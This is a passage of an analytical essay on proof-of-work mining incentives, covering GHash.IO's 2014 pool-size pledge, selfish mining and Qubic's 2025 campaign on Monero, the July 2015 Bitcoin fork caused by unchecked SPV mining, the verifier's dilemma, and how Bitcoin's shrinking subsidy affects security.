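Fifteen people met in London on 9 July, including Todd, Sirer and representatives of mining and investment firms. According to *51% Discussion* (2014), GHash.IO's own record of the meeting, they agreed that none of the existing technical solutions could be put into effect at that time. GHash.IO declared that it was "not aiming to overcome 39.99%" of Bitcoin's hashrate and said it would ask miners to move to other pools if it came close. It invited other pools to make the same promise and planned a committee to raise money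 for a permanent fix.

A promise by the operators to limit the pool's size avoids much of the difficulty in the game above. Getting thousands of miners to leave requires persuading each one that its exit matters, while a manager can control the pool's size directly by turning machines away. Outsiders could also check the promise by counting the pool's blocks, as long as the pool labelled them honestly. They could not check a secret truce between pools over block withholding this way.

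There was no penalty for breaking the promise, however, and the 40% limit was high. By Nakamoto's calculation, a merchant facing an attacker with 40% of the hash rate must wait about 15 hours to be safe. Hacking Distributed called for social pressure to keep every pool under 25%. On 17 July GHash.IO had 33%, according to Finance Magnates, slightly above its share a month earlier. The pool closed in 2016, after a long fall in the price of bitcoin. The pledge may have helped keep it below 40% until then, but most of the drop from 55% came weeks before anyone made the pledge.

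### How a pool can profit with less than half

The proposed limit of 25% comes from an attack that Eyal and Sirer had published a few months earlier. As Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, show, a pool can earn more than its proportional share by selfish mining, which means hiding blocks and releasing them when other miners have wasted work on a shorter branch. It works as follows:

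1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts looking for the next one on top of it.
2. If another miner finds a block first, the pool immediately publishes its own. There are now two branches of equal length, and whichever gains the next block wins.
3. If the pool finds a second block first, it is two ahead. It keeps mining in secret and publishes one block for each block that the others find.
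4. When the lead shrinks to one, the pool publishes everything. Its branch is the longest, so everyone adopts it and the others' recent blocks earn nothing.

In selfish mining, the whole pool acts against the rest of the network and hopes to collect the reward for every block it hides. This differs from block withholding, which a member uses against its own pool.

The result depends on the pool's fraction of the hashrate, α, and on how often it wins ties. Let γ be the fraction of the other miners' hashrate that works on the pool's branch in a tie. Once the difficulty has adjusted, the pool's share of all rewards is:

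(α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³) ÷ (1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α))

| Pool's fraction of hashrate | Others never join its branch (γ = 0) | Half join (γ = 0.5) | All join (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Selfish mining beats honest mining when the pool's share of the hashrate, α, is larger than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the share of the other miners' hashrate that builds on the pool's block in a tie. The threshold is a third if γ is 0, a quarter if γ is one half, and zero if γ is 1. Eyal and Sirer thought that a pool could get γ close to 1 by placing many listening posts in the network, which would spread its block as soon as a rival block appeared. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at one half and the threshold at a quarter. Fees can lower the threshold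 further. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards*, calculate that it falls by 22% when the attacker takes both fees and the fixed reward into account.

GHash.IO's pledge would have left it above these thresholds. With 40% of the hashrate, it could have collected 48% of all rewards through selfish mining, even if no other miners sided with it in ties. Members would have had a strong reason to stay, since each machine in the pool would have earned 1.21 times its normal income and each machine outside 0.86 times. A member would have given up 29% by leaving, compared with 2% in the game above.

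Eyal and Sirer therefore expected miners to join a profitable selfish pool until it had a majority. The pool would then have no reason to admit anyone else and could ignore all blocks found outside it. They acknowledged that some miners would refuse to join out of loyalty to Bitcoin, but guessed they would be too few to matter. GHash.IO's members left in larger numbers than that guess suggests, although leaving did not mean giving up extra income from selfish mining.

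Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz note in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) that there is little sign of selfish mining on Bitcoin, but they cite statistical evidence of it on two smaller currencies, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. Qubic announced that it was mining selfishly on Monero.

### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Monero's proof of work runs on ordinary computer processors, so people can start mining without special machines, and many machines can switch to Monero from other work. Miners together earned only about 430 coins a day, or $120,000, when Ved described the incident in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* in August 2025.

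Qubic, a separate blockchain network, used its miners' processors to mine Monero. It sold the coins and spent the money on bonuses for miners and on buying back and destroying its own token, QUBIC, which supports the token's price. A sponsor can attract miners cheaply this way because selling the coins they mine covers most of their pay. For example, a quarter of Monero's miners together earn about $30,000 a day. A sponsor who sold their coins and paid them 20% more would lose about $6,000 a day.

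Qubic had about 2% of Monero's hashrate in May 2025 and grew quickly. In July, Monero supporters called for a boycott of Qubic's pool. Monero's difficulty became noticeably more erratic from 16 July. Deshe's *The Qubic Minority Report* takes this as a sign that Qubic was already testing selfish mining. On 12 August Qubic claimed a majority, and around that time a branch it had mined replaced six recent blocks on Monero's chain.

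The Qubic community hired Deshe, by his own account one of its harshest critics, to check the claim. Using a key to Qubic's wallet, he proved that Qubic had received the rewards for 250 of the 699 blocks (35.8%) between noon on 11 August and noon on 12 August. Since a selfish miner's share of surviving blocks can exceed its share of hashrate, he concluded that Qubic had at least 28% of the hashrate and that a majority was implausible. By his estimate, a pool with 28% has a 0.3% chance of overturning six blocks in one attempt, so one success in several weeks of attempts did not require a majority.

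### What the blocks show

Blocks on Monero don't reveal who received their reward, so Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, combined several sources to identify Qubic's blocks. They ran their own Monero node, collected discarded blocks from public nodes, and recorded the tasks that Qubic's pool sent to its miners every few seconds. Monero users who had monitored Qubic's network gave them another list of its blocks. Each week, Qubic also published keys that let anyone check which rewards it had received. Of the first 13,000 blocks that Lee and Kim attributed to Qubic, 12,989 also appeared on the users' list.

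Their final count covers 58,944 blocks from August to mid-October 2025. They estimated Qubic's hashrate from its share of all blocks found, including discarded ones. They also identified ten periods of sustained selfish mining by looking for unusual numbers of discarded blocks hour after hour.

| | Whole campaign | Ten suspected periods |
|---|---|---|
| Qubic's share of all blocks found | 23.4% | 28.3% |
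| Qubic's share of the blocks that survived | 22.4% | 25.7% |

Within the ten periods, Qubic's share of blocks found ranged from 23.8% to 38.3%. It approached or exceeded half in a few individual hours, but never over a whole day or week. Those hours are weak evidence that Qubic controlled a majority of the hashrate, because Monero produces about 30 blocks an hour, and a pool with 35% of the hashrate finds more than half of them by luck in about 3% of hours.

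Qubic did not gain from selfish mining either. In the ten periods it lost about a quarter of its blocks, while the other miners lost about 15% of theirs. A selfish miner profits only if the others lose a larger fraction than it does. Lee and Kim estimate that γ was close to zero, because Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing ones. When γ is zero, the threshold for profit is a third of the hashrate, and Qubic's average in these periods was below that. Qubic received 25.7% of the rewards, slightly more than the 24.6% that Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts for a pool of its size, but less than the 28.3% it could have expected from honest mining.

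Some of the losses came from poor execution. At eleven heights, Qubic mined two competing blocks on the same parent, so at least one of each pair was wasted. Its rule for releasing blocks also changed. In some periods it usually published a branch one block longer than the public one. In the busiest period its lead was often two blocks, which was safer but gave up some of the possible gain.

Lower difficulty offset part of Qubic's losses from selfish mining. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so when selfish mining slows the chain, the attacker benefits sooner than on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimate that this earned Qubic about 462 extra blocks between the ten periods. It still ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 that honest mining would have brought. Qubic earned less than its share of hashrate under all 80 definitions of a suspected period that they tried.

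The shortfall of 460 blocks was worth roughly $80,000, at about 0.6 coins a block and Monero's price in mid-October. That excludes the bonuses, but it is a small sum for a campaign that brought Qubic worldwide attention.

### Why one pool retreated and the other carried on

| | GHash.IO | Qubic |
|---|---|---|
| Miners earned | Bitcoin | QUBIC tokens |
| Other uses for their machines | Almost none | Many |
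| Fall in the coin's price | Up to 11% in 12 hours | 1.0% from August to mid-October |
| Pressure on the pool | Members left, operators pledged to limit its size | Boycott, volunteers exposed hidden blocks |
| Result | 31% within days | Still mining selfishly in October |

GHash.IO's members had machines that were useful only for mining Bitcoin and similar coins, so a lasting fall in Bitcoin's price would have hurt them badly. Qubic's miners received a different token and could use their processors for other work if Monero collapsed. In the game with 55 members, leaving was worthwhile only in the row where staying meant a 10% loss. If that loss falls on other people, staying earns 100 and leaving earns 98 whatever the others do. Qubic's miners therefore hardly faced a dilemma, because the loss was an externality, borne by Monero's users and its other miners.

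A boycott has little effect on these miners, because joining it means giving up income to protect a coin they may not own. Any miner who switches off instead of moving to another pool also raises the income of all remaining miners, including Qubic's members.

CEX.IO also had customers to reassure, and its chief information officer publicly promised that it would never attack, whereas Qubic advertised its campaign as a takeover. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) used the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack that profits from weakening a currency, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own becomes more valuable. Lee and Kim raise this as a possible motive for Qubic, but price movements offer little support for it. Monero fell as much as 20% below its price of 1 August but finished only 1.0% below it, while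 QUBIC lost 43.2%. Publicity is a more plausible goal, although QUBIC's fall suggests that the publicity did not last or did not help.

Monero users also tried to interfere directly by connecting monitoring nodes to Qubic's network, matching the tasks it sent out with the solutions that came back, and rebuilding its hidden blocks. When they had enough information, they published a block before Qubic wanted to. Eyal and Sirer had expected infiltrators to try this, and thought a pool manager could catch them by showing different blocks to different members.

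Qubic responded by encrypting its solutions, but the first encryption was so weak that observers recovered the key. It then repeatedly changed its keys and encryption methods. Finally, it left some transactions out of the tasks it sent, so that observers could not rebuild a complete block in time. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the early releases had reduced Qubic's rewards. The volunteers paid for this work themselves, although every Monero user stood to benefit from it.

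### Changing how miners choose a branch

Selfish mining works because honest miners switch to any longer branch as soon as they see it. Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose inertial mining, in which miners switch to a competing branch only if it is at least *I* blocks longer than their own. When nobody attacks, miners behave exactly as they would under Nakamoto's rule, and the change needs no new block format.

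Suppose *I* is 6. A selfish miner with 30% of the hashrate that starts level with the others has only a 0.6% chance of ever getting six blocks ahead, the same as its chance of catching up from six behind. If it fails, its hidden blocks earn nothing. Qubic usually released branches one or two blocks longer than the public one, so miners following this rule would have ignored them.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium if every miner has less than half of the hashrate. The required *I* depends on the largest miner's share and grows without limit as that share approaches half. If a miner has more than half, one miner ends up collecting all the rewards in every equilibrium. The largest Bitcoin pool in 2026 has up to 28%, well below half.

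The model assumes that miners live forever and care only about their long-run fraction of blocks in the longest chain, that each has a fixed amount of hashrate, and that everyone sees a published block at once. These assumptions leave out much of what happened in the two cases. The model treats a pool as one miner, but GHash.IO grew towards half by attracting members. An attacker who wants publicity or a lower coin price may accept losing blocks, as Qubic apparently did. In a real network, two honest miners can also find blocks at nearly the same moment, and a rule that makes miners slow to switch chains would probably make such accidental splits last longer.

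Monero developers proposed two other defences in August 2025. One was based on Publish or Perish, an earlier design that reduces the value of blocks a miner releases late. The other, detective mining, works because an open pool has to tell its members which hidden block to build on. Other pools can join Qubic, learn that block's hash and mine on top of it instead of wasting work on a branch that is about to lose. This requires only new pool software, but it extends the attacker's branch and becomes risky when the attacker hides the transactions. Lee and Kim treat both as proposals still under discussion, and neither would stop a pool that had gained a majority.

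Monero's hashrate has grown since the campaign, from 5.5 GH/s in August 2025 to 7.17 GH/s on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). If the two estimates are comparable, a sponsor would now need about 30% more processors to match Qubic's share. Those processors are still easy to redirect from other work, and their owners would have little reason to refuse a bonus.

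## Mining on unchecked blocks: the Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Under Nakamoto's rule, miners build on the longest chain only if its blocks are valid. To know whether a block is valid, a miner has to download it and check every transaction in it, and nobody pays for that work. On 4 July 2015, miners with about half of Bitcoin's hashrate were building on blocks without checking them.

### Two invalid chains

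A change to Bitcoin's rules called BIP66 took effect that morning. It tightened the format of the digital signatures that authorise payments, and miners who supported it put version number 3 in their blocks. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried that number, upgraded miners were to reject any new block with version number 2. Shortly after the count reached 950, a small miner called BTC Nuggets, which had not upgraded, found a version 2 block. Developers had expected something like this, and the loss should have been limited to BTC Nuggets' one block. But F2Pool and AntPool built on that block, although both had signalled that they would enforce the new rule.

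Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists who found each invalid block, then and in a repeat the next day.

| | 4 July | 5 July |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 02:10 to 03:50 | 21:50 to 23:40 |
| Source of the invalid block | BTC Nuggets | MegaBigPower |
| Blocks that others built on it | F2Pool 4, AntPool 1 | Unknown miners 2 |
| Subsidy lost | 150 bitcoins | 75 bitcoins |

F2Pool and AntPool added five blocks on 4 July, the number that half of the hashrate finds in 100 minutes on average. All five were empty, meaning they contained no payments by users. CoinDesk (2015) cites an estimate by bitcoin.org that the three miners lost about $50,000. The split was short by historical standards. BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* records splits of about 51 blocks in 2010 and 24 in 2013.

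The greater danger was to users. Lightweight wallets, which run on phones and small computers, download only block headers and trust miners to have checked the rest. A payment in BTC Nuggets's block could have appeared in such a wallet with five blocks on top of it, as many as Nakamoto's table lists for protection against an attacker with 10% of the hashrate. Nobody double-spent a payment in the 4 July fork. Bitcoin.org's alert, *Some Miners Generating Invalid Blocks* (2015), warned in a banner that many wallets were vulnerable to double-spending. The site advised their users to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, about five hours, and still gave that advice on 15 July. Users of recent versions of Bitcoin Core, the standard software for running a full node, were safe because the software checked the blocks itself.

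Developers urged the pools to go back to full checking, and bitcoin.org told members to leave pools that did not do so. CryptoCoinsNews reported at the time that the change was well under way, but on 13 July Peter Todd was still unsure whether F2Pool and AntPool had stopped mining on unchecked blocks.

### What a few seconds are worth

Todd explained the practice within minutes of the first reports, in the developers' thread *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (Raystonn, 2015). A new block's header often reaches a miner a few seconds, or even tens of seconds, before the miner has received and checked the whole block, so many miners had changed their software to start building on the header immediately. Developers call this SPV mining, after simplified payment verification, the method that lightweight wallets use.

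A miner who has only the header doesn't know which pending payments the new block contains. Repeating one of them would make the miner's own block invalid, so the miner leaves out all pending payments. The empty block still earns the full subsidy.

A miner that waits ten seconds after each block loses 10/600 of its mining time, or about 1.7% of its revenue. At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, an Antminer S21 XP would lose about 9 cents a day, or 11% of the 77 cents it has left after paying for power. A large pool loses slightly less than 1.7%, because it need not check the blocks it finds itself.

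Skipping the check costs the miner something only when the block is invalid. Let *t* be the time the miner saves per block, *p* the chance that a block is invalid, and *w* the average time the miner then wastes on a worthless branch. Skipping pays if:

*p* × *w* < *t*

Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, pointed out that the miners on the invalid chain had been punished with lost income. But the punishment was small compared with the savings from skipping checks. A pool that saved ten seconds on each of July's 4,464 blocks would have gained about 12 hours of mining. The two forks together lasted three and a half hours, so a pool that wasted its work in both would still have come out ahead unless skipping checks saved it less than about three seconds per block. The forks might have lasted longer, though, if some pools had not gone back to checking.

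The pools could have kept most of this gain without building on the bad block for 100 minutes. Tier Nolan suggested that a miner start on the header, check the full block when it arrives, and give up on the header if the block has not arrived and passed within about a minute. The miner has at most a 10% chance of finding a block in that minute. Nolan calculated that a simpler rule, building on a header only if the miner has checked the block before it, would have kept the invalid chain to one or two blocks. F2Pool's last block extended another unchecked block of its own.

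The pools did not even need these safeguards on 4 July, because the version number is in the header and a miner could have seen that the block was invalid without downloading the whole block. The savings explain why pools started on new blocks early, but carelessness better explains why they stayed on the wrong chain.

### Checking as a public good

A week after the fork, *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* (Wilcox, 2015) described a miner called Charlie the Cheapskate. If everyone else checks blocks, Charlie saves money by not checking them, since invalid blocks are rare. But if all miners reason this way, nobody checks and invalid blocks become dangerous.

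The risk to Charlie rises with the number of others who skip. Suppose a fraction *s* of the hashrate never checks and the rest always does. An invalid block puts the skippers' branch one block ahead, and they leave it only when the valid branch is longer, so the valid branch has to gain two blocks on theirs. In an average ten-minute interval it grows by 1 − *s* blocks and theirs by *s*. The skippers therefore waste:

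*w* = 10 minutes × 2 ÷ (1 − 2*s*)

The table assumes that skipping saves ten seconds per block.

| Fraction of hashrate that skips | Average time wasted per invalid block | Skipping pays if invalid blocks are rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 minutes | 1 in 150 |
| 30% | 50 minutes | 1 in 300 |
| 40% | 100 minutes | 1 in 600 |
| 45% | 200 minutes | 1 in 1,200 |
| 49% | 17 hours | 1 in 6,000 |

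If one block in 6,000 is invalid, or about one every six weeks, miners gain by not checking blocks until 49% of the hashrate skips the check. After that, the next miner does better to check. The rarer invalid blocks are, the closer the equilibrium share of hashrate that skips checking comes to half. If more than half skips, the invalid branch may stay ahead indefinitely, and only people who run their own checking software would refuse the coins on it.

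Checking blocks is a public good in the strict sense. A miner who refuses to extend an invalid branch makes the longest chain more trustworthy for everyone, cannot exclude miners who skip the checks, and loses nothing when they rely on its work. Jorge Timón, another developer, replied to Wilcox that all miners should check. Wilcox answered that such appeals ignore individual incentives, and compared them to asking factories to stop polluting when each factory saves money by dumping its waste.

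Miners also benefit from checking themselves, because they need the full block before they can safely add payments and collect the fees. Nolan considered this incentive enough to make miners check eventually, if not immediately.

Wilcox also worried that someone might exploit the skippers by publishing an invalid block on purpose, to waste their work while mining the valid chain. The gain from this is small, although Timón thought miners who check could gain a lot. The attacker gives up one block, and finds no more blocks than before until the difficulty falls. If the skippers waste five blocks, as on 4 July, the network is six blocks short and the next adjustment lowers the difficulty by about 0.3%. An attacker with 20% of the hashrate then finds 1.2 extra blocks over the following two weeks, for a profit of a fifth of a block.

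### Copying from a rival pool

According to Todd, F2Pool and AntPool joined other pools anonymously as members and read in the tasks they received which block each pool was building on, instead of waiting for headers to reach them over the network. A pool that sent out false tasks would also have misled its other members and lost money. It could have sent them only to the spies if it knew which accounts were theirs, but Todd thought it had little hope of finding out.

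This is a direct form of free riding. The rival does the work of receiving and checking the new block, and the copier treats the rival's decision to build on it as proof that it is valid. If the rival is copying too, perhaps nobody has checked the block.

Copying another pool's choice of transactions is harder, because the tasks leave out the transactions, which a copier would need to publish a block. Small pools that sell their members' partial proofs to a bigger pool work on its blocks, but they pay for the service, so this is not free riding in the same way. Their members rely on the bigger pool to check blocks as well as choose transactions, so an error by the bigger pool would send its hashrate and theirs onto the same invalid block.

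### The verifier's dilemma

Checking a Bitcoin payment usually takes little computing. Ethereum, a network that opened in the same month as the fork, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. The miner who includes a program's run in a block collects a fee, and every other miner is supposed to repeat the run without a fee. In *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) argued that this puts miners in a "verifier's dilemma", in which they either fall behind in the race for the next block by checking or risk building on an invalid block by skipping the check. An attacker can worsen the dilemma by submitting programs that take a long time to check.

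Luu and colleagues proposed a way to make miners check certain kinds of computation correctly. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain that it works only while the amount of checking stays below a threshold. They cite the July 2015 fork as an example of the dilemma, but it fits only partly, because the pools were saving time mainly on receiving data and the error they missed took no computation to find.

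The dilemma is stronger when blocks come faster. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten equal miners, a block every 12 seconds and 3.18 seconds of checking per block. If all blocks are valid and one miner skips the checking, its share of the rewards rises from 10% to about 12%, at the expense of the nine who check. The 3.18 seconds are 26.5% of Ethereum's block interval, but would be only about 0.5% of Bitcoin's ten minutes. Alharby and colleagues found the effect on Ethereum small in 2020, but expected it to grow with the amount of computation allowed per block. Ethereum gave up proof of work in 2022.

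If every miner in this example skips checking, each one's share returns to 10%. As long as no invalid block appears, miners as a group earn exactly what they would if they all checked. The loss therefore falls first on users, because no one checks their payments anymore.

Alharby and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is to check transactions in parallel. If 40% of a block's transactions conflict and the miner has four processors, checking takes 55% of the original time, and the skipper's share of the rewards falls to about 11%. The second is to have a special node deliberately publish invalid blocks, so that skippers regularly lose work. On Bitcoin, the table above implies that one such block in 150 would make skipping unprofitable even if only 10% of the hashrate skipped. But producing these blocks would use two thirds of a percent of the network's hashrate, and someone would have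 to pay for it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying the checkers. A reward for checking does not ensure that anyone checks, while a reward for finding errors attracts nobody if there are none. Their system, TrueBit, therefore forces whoever solves a task to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to a checker who catches it. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to cover the roughly 1,000 checks needed to catch one wrong answer.

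When a checker disputes an answer, the two sides narrow the disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum's miners can check with little work. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the customer would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggests a similar game for Bitcoin, with rewards for miners who challenge an invalid block and penalties for false alarms.

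### What has changed since 2015

Miners now wait less for new blocks because, since 2016, Bitcoin Core has been able to send a block as a list of short codes for its transactions, most of which the receiver already has. In *When is Slower Block Propagation More Profitable for Large Miners?*, Lu and Zhang report that miners were slow to use such methods. They show that a coalition with more than a third of the hashrate can earn more than its fair share of the rewards if its blocks reach outsiders late, because its members can work on the next block while outsiders waste effort on the old one. The two largest pools in 2026 have more than 40% of the hashrate between them, so faster relay is not clearly in the interest of every large miner.

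It has also become harder to slow down block checking on purpose. Some old transactions took time proportional to the square of their size to check. The 2017 Segregated Witness upgrade fixed one cause of this, but others remained. Bitslog's *New quadratic delays in Bitcoin scripts* (2017) describes a simulated block under the new rules that took up to 5.6 seconds to check on one processor, and *Slow Block Validation Attacks*, a post on Jameson Lopp's blog, reports that some issues are still open. *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)* (Julian, 2025) proposes limiting the computation a transaction can demand in proportion to its size. Bitcoin already limits signature checks this way, and the proposal would extend the limit to all operations in a new type of script. The aim is to safely restore operations that developers disabled years ago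 because attackers could use them to overload the network.

The incentive is smaller now but has not gone away. Cao et al. (2024) still list the verifier's dilemma as a problem for Bitcoin's miners. For a pool with 25% of the hashrate, each second of delay after other miners' blocks costs about 0.14 bitcoins a day, or $8,400 at the late-November 2026 price. Fees do little to discourage empty blocks, since a pool that mined one in late November gave up only about 0.6% of the reward. Timón and Nolan both expected the practice to stop paying once fees replace the subsidy, because an empty block would then earn almost nothing.

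## Bitcoin's shrinking subsidy: who pays for security

Users pay very little for Bitcoin's security today, so an empty block earns almost as much as a full one. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) reports that fees averaged 0.0211 bitcoins per block between 11 July and 3 October 2026. The subsidy was 3.125 bitcoins, so fees made up 0.7% of the block reward.

The subsidy halves every 210,000 blocks and will reach zero around 2140. In the table, fees are assumed to stay at 0.021 bitcoins per block.

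| Period starting around | Subsidy (bitcoins) | Block reward (bitcoins) | Fees as a fraction of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.125 | 3.146 | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 1.563 | 1.584 | 1.3% |
| 2036 | 0.391 | 0.412 | 5% |
| 2044 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 18% |
| 2052 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 46% |
| 2056 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 63% |

By 2056 a block would pay about 1% as many bitcoins as it does now. So far, a rising price has more than made up for the halvings. But the price must double every four years to keep the subsidy's dollar value constant, which would take it from $60,000 to about $15 million in 2056.

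Fees have not made up for the shrinking subsidy either. Over the past decade they fell from about 0.28 to 0.02 bitcoins per block, while the price of a bitcoin rose from about $400 to $72,000. In dollars, fees per block rose from roughly $110 to $1,500, still far below the subsidy, which is worth about $226,000 at the higher price.

### What a fee buys

Security resembles a public good because the total hashrate protects every payment and every bitcoin, no matter who pays the miners. A fee, however, buys a place in a block for the sender's own transaction.

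If a million people own bitcoins and an extra dollar of mining is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of them, that dollar produces $10 of benefit. But a user who adds the dollar to a fee gets back only a thousandth of a cent, so each user pays only enough to get a payment through. Raphael Auer of the Bank for International Settlements made this argument in 2019. He noted that users free ride on the other fees in their block and on the fees in later blocks, since later blocks also protect their payment.

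The subsidy avoids this problem because new coins dilute the holdings of every owner, including those who never send a payment. It currently adds about 0.8% a year to a supply of 20.1 million bitcoins.

Fees can still be high if users compete for space. Suppose a block holds 2,000 payments, and each user would pay up to $5 to avoid waiting for a later one. If 1,900 users want to send a payment, they all fit, so they need to pay only the minimum, say one cent, and the miner collects $19. If 2,100 users want to send one, about 10% more, they bid against each other until the fee is close to $5. The miner then collects about $10,000, more than 500 times as much.

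Gur Huberman, Jacob Leshno and Ciamac Moallemi developed this idea by comparing Bitcoin with a company that has a monopoly on a payment system. As Levy and colleagues summarise the model, the company serves only users who value the service highly, and serves them immediately, while Bitcoin serves everyone but makes them wait. Users pay fees to wait less, so a network with enough room for everyone would earn almost nothing. Nothing ties these fees to the amount of security the network needs.

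Full blocks do not guarantee high fees. Blocks were 98% full in the summer of 2026, but Kılıç and Akar estimate that a block filled only with the cheapest payments would have earned its miner 0.0045 bitcoins in fees, or about $330. Many senders were apparently willing to wait, or would not have sent a payment at a higher fee.

### What it takes to deter an attack

How much security users need depends on what an attacker could gain. Budish combines the condition that miners enter until their machines together cost as much as the block pays with the condition that an attack must cost more than it yields.

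Let *B* be the block reward and *V* the value an attacker could steal by reversing payments. If the attacker needs slightly more hashrate than all honest miners for *k* block intervals, the attack costs about *k* × *B*. It is unprofitable only if:

*B* > *V* ÷ *k*

The network has to pay miners for every block, even if nobody ever attacks, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In late November 2026 a block paid about $189,000, so matching the network's computing power for 12 hours, or 72 block intervals, would have cost about $13.6 million. To deter a $1 billion theft by a 12-hour attack, each block would have to pay $13.9 million, or about $730 billion a year, which is 60% of the value of all bitcoins.

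If miners earned only fees, at about $1,150 per block, the 12-hour attack would cost $83,000. Recipients could demand more blocks before accepting a payment, but they would have to wait two months to raise the attacker's cost to $10 million. Auer likewise estimated that payments could take months to become final once the subsidy is gone. The attack may cost less than calculated, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards on its own branch.

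The usual reply is that nobody can rent that much hashrate. Bitcoin mining machines are useful for little else, so an attacker would have to buy them. At the mid-2026 price of an Antminer S21 XP, enough machines to match the network's hashrate would cost about $27 billion, and they might be worthless after the attack.

But this deterrent depends on the attack ruining Bitcoin, which would also ruin the people who own it, and it does not stop an attacker who wants that outcome. The deterrent also shrinks as the subsidy falls. If miners' dollar revenue fell to 1% of today's level and hashrate fell in proportion, the machines would cost $270 million.

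Another reply is that the law also deters attacks on Bitcoin. Someone who steals $1 billion from an exchange may have to identify themselves to open an account, and the exchange can go to court. Budish accepts that such outside support matters, but his argument is about proof of work without it. If courts deter attacks, taxpayers are paying for part of Bitcoin's security.

### Why miners might wait

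A smaller reward reduces the number of machines that miners can afford to run. If most of the reward comes from fees, miners may also switch their machines off for part of every block interval, because each block takes the highest-fee transactions and the next block is worth little until new ones arrive. This idle time is called the mining gap.

Let *S* be the subsidy, *f* the fees that arrive per minute, *H* the total hashrate, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for a minute, and *T* the average number of minutes between blocks. If every machine runs all the time, a unit of hashrate finds a block in any given minute with probability 1/(*H* × *T*). A block found *t* minutes after the previous one pays *S* + *f* × *t*. Running the machine therefore covers its cost only when:

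*S* + *f* × *t* ≥ *c* × *H* × *T*

The right-hand side is what the whole network spends on running its machines during an average interval. Suppose fees arrive at 0.01 bitcoins per minute and the network spends 0.006 bitcoins per minute, or 0.06 per ten-minute interval. Machines are worth running from the start of the interval if the subsidy is at least 0.06, but with no subsidy they lose money for the first six minutes.

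If all miners waited six minutes, though, blocks would take 16 minutes on average. The difficulty would fall, each guess would become more valuable, and miners would start sooner. Once the average is back at ten minutes, the wait is:

gap = (*c* × *H* × *T* − *S*) ÷ (*f* + *c* × *H*)

| Subsidy | Gap | Average time spent mining | Hashrate an attacker needs to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 or more | none | 10 minutes | 50% of the total |
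| 0.03 | 1.9 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 45% |
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 6.25 minutes | 38% |

The last column assumes that the attacker mines all the time, because someone who profits from reversing a payment has no reason to wait for fees. In the bottom row, honest miners work only 62.5% of the time, so an attacker with 62.5% of their hashrate produces blocks just as fast.

In *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) analysed a network with no subsidy, in which miners switch off after each block until enough fees accumulate to cover their running costs. If running every machine all the time would cost exactly as much as the fees bring in, this gap in mining halves the network's effective hashrate. They conceded that switching machines on and off every ten minutes might be impractical.

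Adding machines makes the gap longer. If the hashrate in the example doubles and there is no subsidy, the gap grows from 3.75 to about 5.5 minutes, and an attacker needs only 31% of the total instead of 38%. But 31% of the larger total is about 45% more hashrate than the attacker needed before. Kılıç and Akar prove that, in general, an attacker needs a smaller fraction but a larger amount of hashrate as the total grows.

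### Large miners wait longer

The formula assumes that each miner is too small to affect the others. *The Gap Game* (Tsabary and Eyal, 2018) instead studies a few miners of different sizes, each choosing when to start. In one example, the subsidy is twice the fees that build up in an average interval, and miners have only running costs. With ten-minute blocks, a miner with an eighth of the hashrate starts after 1.6 minutes, one with a quarter after 2.6 minutes and one with half after 4.5 minutes.

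A small miner that waits will probably lose the block to someone else. When a large miner starts early, it often just finds a block sooner that it would have found anyway, and collects lower fees for it. Tsabary and Eyal found that miners could therefore gain by joining together. In their most extreme case, with two equal miners and very little subsidy, only about 10% of the hashrate was effectively in use.

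Kim and Seo (2024), in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, proved that larger miners start later, and found the exact condition for having no gap. If the largest miner has a fraction *q* of the hashrate, the reward available immediately after a block must be at least:

*c* × *H* × *T* + (*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) × (average fees that build up before the next block)

In the example above, where the largest miner has 20%, the threshold is 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.085 bitcoins. If fees double and running costs stay the same, it rises to 0.11. Higher fees can cause a gap because they give the largest miner more to gain by waiting. When it waits, small miners earn more per machine, since the difficulty is lower and they can start before it does.

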